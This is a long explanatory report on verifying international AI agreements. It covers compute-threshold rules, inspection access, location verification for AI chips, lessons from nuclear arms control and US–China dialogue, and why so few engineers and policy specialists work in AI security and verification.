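An engineer can calculate how likely a check is to catch a violation, but deciding whether that chance is high enough, and what should happen after an alarm, is political. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates this with the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the suspicious sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

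Suppose that 100 unexplained tremors occurred in a year and ten of them were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would give them a 27 per cent chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven visits a 53 per cent chance. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. A seismologist could calculate these chances but could not learn from them which one a government should accept, and Daley points out that neither three nor seven came from a technical expert. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

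The specialists who do this work in AI include policy researchers, lawyers, diplomats and former arms-control officials. They turn political commitments into measurable rules, negotiate access for inspectors, write technical standards and advise governments.

### Turning a promise into a rule

Two governments might promise to warn each other before training a dangerous model. No instrument measures danger, so rule writers look for something measurable that tends to go with it, usually the amount of computation used in training. In Daley's example, the United States and China must declare any training run above a set amount in advance and let the other side monitor it. The total is

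$$C = N \times R \times u \times t$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $R$ is the most operations each can do in a second, $u$ is the fraction of that rate they achieve and $t$ is the time in seconds. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations a second, has a maximum rate of $10^{20}$. An American executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required companies to report clusters of that size. At 40 per cent of its maximum rate, the cluster would take about 29 days to reach $10^{26}$ operations.

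A rule that only required developers to declare any run above $10^{26}$ operations would be easy to get round. A developer could split the run between four data centres and claim that each did a separate, smaller one. Many chips also work faster with less precise numbers, so the rule has to define how to count operations that use them. Daley adds that the two sides must agree on how large an undeclared run the system has to detect, with what probability and how quickly.

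The rule would also become outdated. If developers halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, after three years a training run just below the limit could match one that would originally have needed about eight times the limit. Models can also gain abilities without a new training run, by computing for longer when they answer a question. Someone therefore has to write a revision procedure that neither state can use to block every change or to force one through.

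A policy specialist can sometimes save engineers years of work by choosing a goal that is easier to verify. Harack and colleagues judged that states could already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared AI project, but expected detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years of serious effort.

### Negotiating what inspectors may see

For two decades, American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory and x-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, uses this example to show how a treaty can work without trust. The inspectors did not need to see the production line or x-ray smaller containers. Reaching such an arrangement requires someone who understands both the weapon and what the factory's owner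 wants to hide.

AI data centres are harder to divide up this way. Daley draws on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compared missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and built for one purpose, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large AI cluster is as easy to spot as a silo, but it has many uses, like a fermenter. The same chips may serve customers in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that an inspector's visit exposes less.

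Negotiators also have to consider that a series of harmless-looking reports might together reveal how often a company runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. A state could store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. Daley therefore wants the inspected side to be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley calls this property filterability, and nobody has shown that it can be achieved against a hostile state.

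Software may make some of this easier. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that people remember what they see, but programmers can write code that keeps only what the job requires, and both sides can read it beforehand. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated the approach with private data from more than one organisation. A human inspector can still notice something no programmer thought of, such as an unlisted cable, so negotiators may want both inspectors and software.

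The parties also have to agree on how to respond when monitoring detects a possible violation. Daley suggests settling in advance what counts as a significant breach, with penalties that rise from extra inspections to a loss of market access. If a state learns of a forbidden model only after the other side has trained and copied it, it is too late to prevent anything. Engineers can speed up detection, but that doesn't help if officials then spend six months arguing over whether to send inspectors.

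### Chip location verification, from paper to product

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but its officials have no reliable way to find out where a chip goes after its first sale. In 2024, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed a remedy in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The two researchers rejected satellite positioning because someone can fake the signal with equipment costing about $200, and because it may not work inside a data centre. They preferred to time messages:

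1. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a message.
2. The chip signs a reply with a secret key that proves its identity.
3. The server measures the time $t$ between sending the message and receiving the reply.
4. No signal can travel faster than some speed $v$, so the chip's distance $d$ from the server satisfies

$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in ordinary optical fibre. If a server in Tokyo sends a message to a chip and gets a reply five milliseconds later, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 750 kilometres, and mainland China is more than 1,000 kilometres from Tokyo. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot make it travel faster than light. The method is therefore much more secure for showing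 that a chip is not in China than for showing exactly where it is.

Brass and Aarne thought the scheme could run on software alone and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Its main weakness is that if a smuggler extracts the secret key, a different device near the server can answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by small physical peculiarities instead. They correctly identified up to 100 per cent of chips, but only in small tests.

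The US government took up the idea quickly. In January 2025, the Commerce Department named timed messages as one way for some foreign buyers to show that chips had not left the approved country (rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*). In May, the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule containing this provision. Two days later, on 15 May, eight members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips (Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025)). In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location features to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern.

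Reuters reported on 10 December 2025 that Nvidia had built location verification technology that could help fight chip smuggling (*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025)). According to TechInformed's account of the Reuters report, the software would estimate a chip's location partly from how long the chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia made the finished service, Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026 (Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026)).

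Nvidia itself described the tool more modestly in its December announcement, as an optional way to monitor the health of chips that customers would install themselves, and did not mention smuggling. When the service launched, Nvidia listed inventories, alerts and attestation among its features, but not location verification. Nvidia has built something close to the mechanism that Brass and Aarne described, but a smuggler can decline to install it, so using it to enforce export controls would require a law or a condition of sale.

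It is also hard to say how much of this IAPS caused. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, internet companies already estimated locations from response times, and both the White House and Congress were pressing for action on smuggling. The paper's contribution was to match a known technique to a problem officials already had, and to describe its likely cost and limits. This did not require a career in chip design. According to IAPS's *Compute Policy*, Brass had led a cyber analysis team at a medical-device security start-up and has a degree in politics and international relations, while Aarne has degrees in computer science and data science.

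### Writing the standard

If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department will have to write standards for checking where chips are, according to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. GeoComply sells location-checking technology and would benefit from such a law. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the draft bill's sponsors had not specified how to verify location if an attacker compromises the protected part of a chip, or what the penalty should be for customers who fake location signals.

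A standards writer has to fill such gaps with instructions that a manufacturer can follow and a tester can check. The writer must decide how often and how quickly each chip has to answer the landmark servers, who runs those servers, and how long anyone may keep the results. A chip that stops answering may have been smuggled or sent for repair, so the standard also needs a way to report repairs.

Small choices in a standard can create a lot of work for investigators. Suppose a million chips are tested once a day and a compliant chip fails once in 10,000 tests. Investigators would receive 100 false alarms every day. Ordinary changes to internet routes alter response times, so the standard might require several failed tests from different servers before anyone opens a case. IAPS's later publication *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes timed messages as a first line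 of detection that can trigger a video or on-site inspection. The messages reveal little about chips still in transit or in a warehouse.

The people writing the standard will also hear conflicting claims about whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a member of Congress who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement them. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) gives both accounts, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review. Foster has designed chips, according to TechSpot, but he admits that Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests to confirm his account. A department with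 its own engineers and a few test chips would not have to rely on either account.

### Advising officials

Advisers explain to officials what a technology can do, and to engineers what officials could realistically adopt. Some used to be engineers. Erich Grunewald, who wrote *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) with Tim Fist, was a software engineer, and Fist spent five years working on AI chips and software.

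Governments also need this kind of help in negotiations. The United States and China held one round of AI talks in Geneva in 2024, which made little progress. Foreign Ministry officials, rather than technical experts, led the Chinese delegation, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want both countries to pair senior officials with technical experts in future talks. They also want the talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, well short of arms control. Even supporters of dialogue therefore disagree about whether it should lead to verification.

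Countries without frontier AI companies could also employ specialists. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that Australia would be a credible verifier because it has no leading AI company to favour. Australia hosts 21 stations of the network that monitors for nuclear tests, and its safeguards office researches verification methods. Its new AI Safety Institute has $29.9 million over four years. But the safeguards office deals with nuclear and chemical treaties, the AI institute has no explicit mandate for verification, and no body connects the two. A specialist seeking this work in the Australian government would therefore have no obvious office to join.

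### What nuclear specialists can teach

Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, and James McKeon think AI researchers often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. They explain in *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme is not supplying material for weapons. Arms-control verification lets states check each other's compliance with an agreement, such as a limit on missiles. A national regulator inspecting its country's AI companies might learn more from the IAEA, while two rival states checking each other would need something closer to arms control.

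Panda and McKeon describe definitions and mechanics as "really annoying (and critical)". An agreed definition can give inspectors a number to plan around. The IAEA, for example, aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which for plutonium is eight kilograms, in time for others to respond. Nobody has agreed on a comparable figure for AI.

They also advise assembling technical advisers and preparing technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely. There is some support for this in the history of nuclear arms control. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiments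 to see how well their instruments worked. Daley warns that 20 years is too long for AI and suggests shorter rounds of testing, which could begin as separate national exercises or unofficial ones.

Panda and McKeon propose an expert verification exchange and say the nuclear and AI communities need to talk more. Some of this has begun. In April 2026, about 60 arms-control professionals, early-career researchers and students spent two days studying past treaties for possible lessons for AI governance. One result was *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), which examines how to measure the strength of verification in arms-control agreements. The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, runs a programme that gives mid-career security specialists practical experience of AI. In *Two Black Boxes*, Murphy recounts the first group's week in the San Francisco area.

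These specialists also know how opponents of a treaty use technical doubt. During the test-ban debates, scientists worried that a state could muffle an explosion by detonating it in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it would be. Opponents of a ban assumed ideal conditions for cheating, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the danger of getting caught. Daley expects the same argument over AI, where someone can always describe one more way to hide a training run. Daley recommends that both sides agree on the assumed attacker before testing, have independent groups repeat the tests, and publish how uncertain the results are, though sensitive methods could stay secret.

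Panda and McKeon think politics has been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology, and expect the same for AI. A young engineer should therefore be cautious about assuming that a better device will produce an agreement. But Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that enough preparation could reduce the difficulties of verifying AI to a level that nuclear arms control had managed. Both views can be right if preparation doesn't create political interest but makes an agreement possible when that interest appears.

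### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The computation needed for a given AI ability keeps falling as researchers improve their methods, whereas the amount of plutonium a bomb needs changes little because physics sets it. Harack and colleagues include this fall in computation among their pessimistic assumptions about verification, along with the possibility that developers will be able to train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

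Another difference is that a model's weights, unlike plutonium, can be copied, so a thief with one copy can make thousands more. Inspectors who arrive after the training run cannot count the copies as they could count warheads. Companies also own most of the leading AI models, so a treaty between governments would depend on businesses with their own secrets and incentives.

The most serious difference may be strategic. Some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that neither could safely win a war. If a government believes that a lead in AI will give it lasting dominance, it has much less reason to accept limits or even to warn its rival. Daley therefore draws methods from the nuclear comparison but does not assume that the United States and China share the interests that made some Cold War treaties possible.

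### Why knowledge of China is a skill in its own right

A verification scheme between the United States and China has to work for Chinese officials, companies and engineers. One reason it needs specialists is language. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a promise about AI *anquan* could concern accidents, cyberattacks or political control of information. A negotiator who reads only the English version may not realize which meaning the other side intends.

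Specialists also need to know how each government works. China's Foreign Ministry led its delegation in Geneva, but other agencies regulate the country's AI companies, so specialists have to know which agency could order a data centre to admit inspectors. The Chinese and US governments also announce things differently. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that Beijing presented the planned AI dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit, while Washington initially issued no matching statement.

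American officials regard location verification as a way to stop chip smuggling, but China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips. Nvidia denies there are any. Reusing location verification in a treaty could therefore alarm the Chinese officials whose cooperation the treaty needs. Someone who knows the Chinese industry would also ask how the scheme covers data centres that use Huawei's chips, since Nvidia's software would not cover them.

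Participants in the Berkeley workshop concluded in spring 2026 that few people in mainland China seem to have worked on the treaty side of the problem. Carnegie Endowment (2026) described research on the safety of the most advanced models as relatively new there. But the wider community is growing. Researchers at Tsinghua University and two other Chinese institutions have launched a research network on AI development and safety. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, says the leaders of frontier companies in both countries have begun to speak more openly about preparing for much more capable AI.

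Researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University on 10 March 2026 to compare US and Chinese rules for frontier AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. The forum's paper on verification, published on 24 November, has twelve authors from China and the West. One of them, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, has spent years translating Chinese writing about AI into English.

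Shih and colleagues propose turning shared goals into concrete claims that each country can check. They discuss three approaches that could work together: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Examples are presumably human inspectors, cryptographic proofs and equipment in data centres. They also consider how the two countries could do research and development that both would trust. If only one side designs a device, the other has to search it for hidden functions, but engineers who build it together can settle some doubts about it during the design.

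Shih and colleagues say that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing, as well as discussions with public authorities and industry. The paper shows that Chinese and Western scholars can at least agree on a description of the problem. It is not evidence that many people in China now work on it, because the paper's contributors may work full-time on something else.

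## Why do so few qualified people enter?

Many thousands of people work as firmware engineers, network specialists and security staff, but very few work on AI security or verification. Recruiters, funders and career advisers give several reasons. There are figures on pay, the output of training programmes and citizenship, though many come from neighbouring industries. The evidence on which skills are scarcest, and on the lack of supervisors, is mostly the opinion of people who recruit for the field or fund it.

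### The skills take years to learn

Chaver thinks three groups are in the shortest supply. The first is mid-career security engineers who have worked for a frontier company, a very large cloud provider or a national security agency. The second is people who know AI systems in depth, especially their infrastructure and hardware. The third is people who can persuade governments or companies to adopt a protection, including by writing standards for it. Chaver would also welcome formal verification experts, founders and academic security researchers, but warns that it can be hard to turn academic work into something companies will adopt.

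80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide *AI security* lists the worst shortages in infrastructure security, verification and hardware. The two lists largely agree, but they come from the same small professional circle, so they are not really independent. Neither gives the number of unfilled posts or how long employers take to fill them.

Job advertisements are better evidence that experience matters. OpenAI asked for at least seven years of experience for one hardware security post and ten for another. Someone who starts a four-year degree in 2027 and then works for seven years would qualify for the first post in 2038. Harack and colleagues allowed five years for making data-centre rules verifiable, and that period would probably be over by then. The field therefore has to recruit people who already have most of the skills.

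Part of what they learn is what 80,000 Hours calls a security mindset. A new engineer might test whether a network tap hashes every packet correctly, while someone who has spent years attacking devices would also ask what the tap does in the half-second after its power fails. 80,000 Hours thinks this mindset takes longer to develop than a working knowledge of AI.

Moving between industries also takes time. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026) cites a 2023 government survey in which chip firms said that engineers new to the industry typically need one or two years of extra training. Chip factories use very specialised processes, however. A network engineer who starts building taps might need much less training, because the equipment is familiar and only the purpose is new.

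The job advertisements from Amodo and TamperSec show that some posts don't require long experience. So the long training explains the shortage of senior people better than it explains why the field has so few people overall.

### Many posts need two professions in one person

A machine-learning engineer may know how a model runs but not how a spy would attack the server, and a security engineer may have the opposite problem. 80,000 Hours says that people with both kinds of knowledge are relatively rare even inside frontier companies. According to Chaver, policy research organisations such as RAND need people with a strong technical security background, policy skills and an understanding of catastrophic risks.

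Posts that require several skills are hard to fill because each extra requirement quickly shrinks the pool of candidates. Suppose one security engineer in ten knows how large AI models run, and one in ten can write a brief that an official would use. If the two abilities are unrelated, only ten engineers in every thousand have both. These proportions are invented, since nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

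Other employers increasingly want people with both security and AI skills. According to SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026), the share of cybersecurity postings in the G7 countries that ask for AI skills rose from 14.2 to 28.5 per cent in a year. Many of those employers may only want someone who can use AI tools, not someone who knows how a data centre serves a frontier model. Even so, a security engineer who learns about AI now has many more jobs to apply for.

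Employers may be partly responsible for this obstacle. 80,000 Hours says that most AI security roles require little or no knowledge of AI at the start, because a security professional can learn it on the job. It also says that leaders in AI safety tend to know a lot about AI and little about security, and sometimes don't notice that cybersecurity researchers have already had their ideas. An organisation with such leaders might gain more from hiring a good security engineer who knows nothing about AI than from spending another year looking for someone who knows both. A large company can also pair an AI specialist with a security specialist, which is harder for a team of three.

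### Training programmes mostly produce machine-learning researchers

The usual way into AI safety research is a fellowship, a programme of a few months in which newcomers do a project under a mentor. According to a spring 2026 review of hiring in AI safety, fellowships were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates that year. That is about twice the 1,100 full-time equivalents that McAleese counted across AI safety in 2025. Many programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants.

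Few of these graduates are likely to be the people Chaver is looking for. The review found that the programmes mainly train technical researchers and that very few develop people for AI security. It found 15 to 20 fellowships for policy and governance, with graduates probably in the mid-hundreds each year. The totals are rough, because the reviewer had been in the field for only four months and took some of the figures from unpublished research, but the imbalance is so large that it would probably remain even if they were off by a good deal.

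The review cites an analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board in which nearly half of the jobs listed at AI companies required information security skills. The board's staff choose which jobs to list, so this is not the share of all jobs at those companies, but it suggests that the fellowships are training people for other kinds of jobs.

If only 2 per cent of the year's fellows went into AI security or verification, that would be 40 to 50 people, roughly as many as the 40 to 60 full-time equivalents in Chaver's estimate. Some fellows are already suitable, such as the MATS fellows who worked on detecting altered models.

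A few months is too short to turn a machine-learning student into a firmware engineer, but it may be long enough to teach an experienced firmware engineer what a verification scheme needs. New programmes would therefore probably achieve more by recruiting from the hardware and security industries than by adding places for students. Coefficient Giving seems to agree, as Chaver writes that it is interested in funding projects that train security engineers in AI risk.

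### Too few people can supervise beginners

Suppose a team has two senior engineers, and each can supervise three juniors without neglecting other work. The team can take six juniors, whether ten good people apply or a thousand. If the seniors are too busy to take anyone, then five years later the team may still have only two people who can supervise.

MATS Research, which runs the fellowships, found this problem across AI safety. In the last quarter of 2025 it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at companies, think tanks, nonprofits and government bodies. Many talented junior people were trying to enter the field, but organisations could not supervise them, even when they had the money, so employers looked for people who could set their own direction and contribute almost immediately.

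With so little time to correct a hiring mistake, employers relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from someone they trusted, ahead of interviews, qualifications and even publications. Ordinary academic references counted for little because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". This probably hurts hardware engineers in particular, since an engineer with 15 years at a network equipment maker may not know anyone whose opinion an AI safety organisation would trust.

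Frontier companies also avoided the risk by relying heavily on engineers they already employed, who knew the company's systems, for jobs that turn safety research into working products. Some large organisations had enough senior staff to supervise more people, but internal limits on headcount prevented them from hiring.

The interviews have clear limits. MATS Research chose the organisations itself and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. Most interviews concerned technical AI safety, with fewer on governance, and the published account has no separate findings for security or hardware. MATS also has an interest in concluding that fellowships are an important source of recruits. A reader who asked how well the previous edition's 2024 predictions had held up was told that nobody had formally checked.

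Some evidence from outside AI safety suggests that employers prefer experience. In the G7 job postings that SC Media describes, cybersecurity roles with senior titles grew by 65 per cent and junior roles by 5.9 per cent. The AI Workforce Consortium, which produced the figures, calls this an "experience paradox" because employers want advanced skills even for entry-level posts. MATS's interviewees expected AI tools to further reduce demand for junior technical work.

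There is less evidence about AI security itself, but it points the same way. 80,000 Hours says the field has far more junior than senior people, and warns newcomers that their colleagues may lack the security experience to give useful feedback. An able beginner could therefore get a job and still learn little from it.

### Larger employers can pay more

The best pay figures come from job advertisements from OpenAI and TamperSec. The bottom of OpenAI's range for a host assurance engineer is $106,000 a year above the top of TamperSec's range for an embedded systems engineer in San Francisco.

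| Employer and post | Advertised pay |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, hardware security architect | $293,000–$490,000 |
| OpenAI, host assurance engineer | $266,000–$445,000 plus shares |
| OpenAI, systems software engineer for its own hardware | $230,000–$385,000 plus shares |
| TamperSec, embedded systems engineer | $130,000–$160,000 in San Francisco; £50,000–£70,000 in London |
| TamperSec, electronic engineer | $120,000–$150,000 in San Francisco; £45,000–£65,000 in London |
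| Amodo, firmware engineer | £40,000–£75,000 |

The comparison exaggerates the gap for any one person, because OpenAI's positions are more senior and TamperSec's advertisement did not give a year. A fair test would compare offers made to the same engineer by both companies and by the chip makers and cloud companies that compete for the same people.

*AI security*, from 80,000 Hours, is more encouraging about pay. It says that nonprofits and small companies can, surprisingly, match the pay for other security roles, while governments pay less and frontier companies "pay a lot". However, it gives no figures and aims to encourage people to apply. The older 80,000 Hours guide to AI hardware careers warned that people who enter the chip industry for experience may find it hard to leave for lower-paid policy or research work, and suggested saving more than usual to prepare.

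Engineers do seem to choose better-paid work. According to a July 2026 study by the consultancy McKinsey, the chip industry group SEMI and the US National Science Foundation, reported in *Chip worker shortfall endangers US factory revival* (Eastland and Smillie), only about 3 per cent of American engineering students go on to work in the chip industry, and most choose better-paid software fields such as AI. Chip jobs are not badly paid by ordinary standards. The headline of *US chip fabs face massive 157,000 worker shortfall* (Morales, 2026) mentions six-figure salaries. A small verification firm has to compete for hardware engineers with the chip industry, which is itself losing them to software companies.

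Some people who join frontier companies for the high pay still work in AI security. OpenAI, for example, hires some of them to protect its models. But high pay draws people away from outside research and from verification, where no employer can offer shares in OpenAI. Pay therefore probably affects where the specialists work more than how many there are.

### Citizenship, clearance and location

Some government posts are open only to citizens, and some require a security clearance, an official decision that a person can be trusted with secrets. The investigation into a candidate's finances, past conduct and foreign contacts can take months. 80,000 Hours says that being able to get a clearance "keeps important options open" in AI security, though it does not treat one as essential. It also says that much of the most important work is in the United States, with the United Kingdom second.

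The chip industry gives an idea of how many engineers a citizenship rule could exclude. Karsten and Koslosky report a 2022 estimate that 22 per cent of engineers and software developers in the American semiconductor industry were not US citizens. The share may be higher among people with advanced degrees, because international students made up six in ten of those who graduated in 2024 from advanced-degree courses in chip-related engineering and computer science in America.

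These figures describe who might be ineligible, not how many people AI security employers have turned away. Many posts have no such rule, and TamperSec hires in London as well as San Francisco. The exclusion probably matters most in government and national security work. It could spread to frontier companies if they adopt the SL5 draft, which includes clearance-style vetting for everyone.

Clearance is an extra difficulty for verification because the best way to get to know the Chinese industry is to live, study or work in China, which may make an American clearance slower or harder to get. An agreement would also need engineers on both sides, so the field can't solve this by recruiting only Americans who qualify for clearance.

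Location also limits who can do policy work. Specialists in American policy usually need to spend a lot of time in Washington, and those who work on European Union rules usually need to live in Brussels. A hardware engineer in Taiwan or Bavaria may be qualified for these jobs but unable to take any of them without moving their family abroad.

Governments also hire slowly. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) notes that most people with up-to-date AI expertise work outside government, and that permanent recruitment is often slow and rigid. It proposes that the United States arrange in advance to bring in outside experts during a crisis. Temporary staff could help investigate the theft of a model, but they would be less useful for a standard that takes three years to write.

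### Is there a shortage of engineers everywhere?

An economy-wide shortage of engineers would largely explain why the field is so small. The latest forecasts for the American chip industry do look alarming, with SEMI projecting a shortfall of 127,000 to 157,000 workers by 2030. According to In Business Phoenix's *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge*, the industry will need about 189,000 more full-time workers between 2026 and 2030, including 104,000 engineers. The projected supply is about 62,000 workers, which gives the lower shortfall figure of 127,000.

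The forecast depends on companies building the factories they have announced, and the study recommends continued public funding for training, which would benefit SEMI's members. So far, jobs in chip and electronic component manufacturing have fallen by 8 per cent, from about 401,000 in 2023 to 368,400 in March 2026, according to official statistics quoted in *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce (2026 Benchmark Report)* (2026) by Amtec, a staffing firm. The industry could still run short of workers later, but the missing 157,000 are mostly people for jobs that don't exist yet.

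Training can outpace hiring. Karsten and Koslosky report that more than 900 people completed a ten-day course for chip technicians in Arizona, but many of the graduates who answered a survey were still looking for work because employers had slowed their hiring. Engineers are harder to find than technicians. In the McKinsey study, nearly three-quarters of chip employers reported significant difficulty hiring engineers.

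The figures for cybersecurity are also mixed. In June 2025, CompTIA's *CyberSeek expands cybersecurity workforce data coverage and enhances user experience* reported that the United States had roughly 74 available workers for every 100 that employers wanted. NIST's *New CyberSeek Updates Reveal 57,000 Increase in Cybersecurity Job Openings* (2025) reported 57,000 more vacancies, also based on CyberSeek data.

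However, some employers with vacancies are short of money at least as much as they are short of candidates. ISC2 (2025), a membership body for cybersecurity professionals, surveyed 16,029 of them, and 36 per cent reported budget cuts and 24 per cent layoffs. According to ITPro's *Cyber budget cuts are slowing down*, 33 per cent said their organisations lacked the resources to staff their teams adequately, and 29 per cent said they could not afford people with the skills they needed.

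MeriTalk's *ISC2 report cyber experts say they need skills more than headcount* explains that in 2025 ISC2 declined for the first time to publish an estimate of the global shortage of cybersecurity workers, because its survey respondents thought missing skills mattered more than missing staff. Of them, 59 per cent reported critical or significant skills shortages in their teams. SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), which surveyed about 1,000 people, similarly found that 60 per cent of organisations said their teams lacked the right skills. SANS sells security training, so it has a reason to prefer that diagnosis.

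Together, the surveys suggest that employers in both industries struggle to find experienced people at the pay they offer. None measures AI security or verification separately. The chip figures are particularly indirect evidence because they mostly concern factories, whereas AI verification needs people who design circuits, write firmware and attack devices.

A general shortage of workers also can't explain why the field is so small. Doubling Chaver's 40 to 60 full-time equivalents would take at most 60 more people, which is less than 0.06 per cent of the 104,000 extra engineers the chip industry says it needs, or about one for every 270 people who answered ISC2's survey. A tight labour market makes those 60 people more expensive and slower to recruit, but they almost certainly exist. Whether anyone has a job to offer them depends on funding and on how many organisations do this work.

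### Many engineers may never have heard of the field

A radar engineer with the right skills for recognising tampering is unlikely to come across AI verification, and the ambiguous job title doesn't help. Much of the recruiting happens on discussion sites and job boards read mainly by people who already care about AI risk. Cankaya's call for recruits and Chaver's post both address hardware and security specialists, but someone still has to show those specialists the posts.

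No survey seems to have asked hardware or security engineers whether they know that this work exists. The closest evidence is about the much larger semiconductor industry. Karsten and Koslosky list low public awareness of semiconductor careers among the problems that colleges face, and Taylor Roundtree of McKinsey told Eastland and Smillie that chipmaking "just isn't a natural career" for many school counsellors and professors to recommend. If students overlook an industry that employs hundreds of thousands of Americans, probably few engineers know about a field with a few dozen full-time workers. This is only an inference, and the evidence is about students, while the people who most need to hear about verification are experienced engineers.

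A cheap survey could measure awareness. A random sample of 400 engineers who work on FPGAs, firmware or network equipment would give the share who had heard of AI verification to within about five percentage points. The survey should also ask those who had heard of it why they had not applied. Some may doubt that advanced AI is dangerous enough to justify the work, or that two rival governments will ever use the devices. 80,000 Hours says that far fewer security professionals focus on worst-case scenarios than on the modest harms of current models, which could reflect ignorance of the field or disagreement with it. Advertising would help with ignorance, but engineers who have heard the argument and rejected it would need a better argument, or perhaps a higher salary.

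## Why are there so few jobs and organisations?

An engineer who wants to work on AI verification has few employers to choose from. Most of the published ideas come from organisations that write papers, and someone else has to build the equipment based on them. Building it usually costs much more than writing the paper, and no law or treaty yet requires anyone to buy it.

### From a paper to a working product

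Chaver describes progress in the field as a chain. A policy research organisation such as RAND identifies a goal, like protecting model weights, and suggests ways to reach it. A technical organisation turns a suggestion into something usable. Companies or governments then adopt it because someone sells it to them, it becomes part of an industry standard or free software, or a regulator demands it.

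Chaver considers the policy research organisations the most mature part of the chain and says several could take on more staff. The technical organisations are "often missing". Location verification passed through every stage of the chain because Nvidia already had the chips, the engineers and customers who might want the same software to monitor their machines. RAND's Security Level 5 has not, because much of the equipment it needs is not yet on sale.

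The network tap shows how much work the middle of the chain involves. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design and run a simulation. Someone now has to build the tap at full speed, pay people to attack it as a state would, fix whatever they break, and persuade the owner of a working data centre to install it.

Chaver doesn't count how many proposals lack a builder, so the size of the gap is a matter of judgement. The gap in verification has narrowed since January 2026. Amodo is building its pilot system, and Lucid Computing has fitted instruments to racks of Nvidia H100 servers so that a government-funded red team can try to defeat the instruments. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the red team has authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Both projects are the kind of work Chaver found missing, but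 they are still tests.

A good prototype could still stall before it comes into use. Chaver finds few technical standards that legislators could adopt, and few meetings where the industry could agree on a standard.

### Who could employ the engineers?

Chaver suggests three kinds of organisation for building prototypes outside frontier companies: a non-profit laboratory, a contract engineering firm and a start-up. Universities and governments could also do some of the work.

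| Employer | What it would produce | Who would pay | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit laboratory | Open designs that anyone can use | Philanthropists or governments | The money may run out before anyone adopts the design |
| Contract engineering firm, such as Amodo | A prototype built to a customer's specification | Whoever commissions it | The customer has to know what to ask for |
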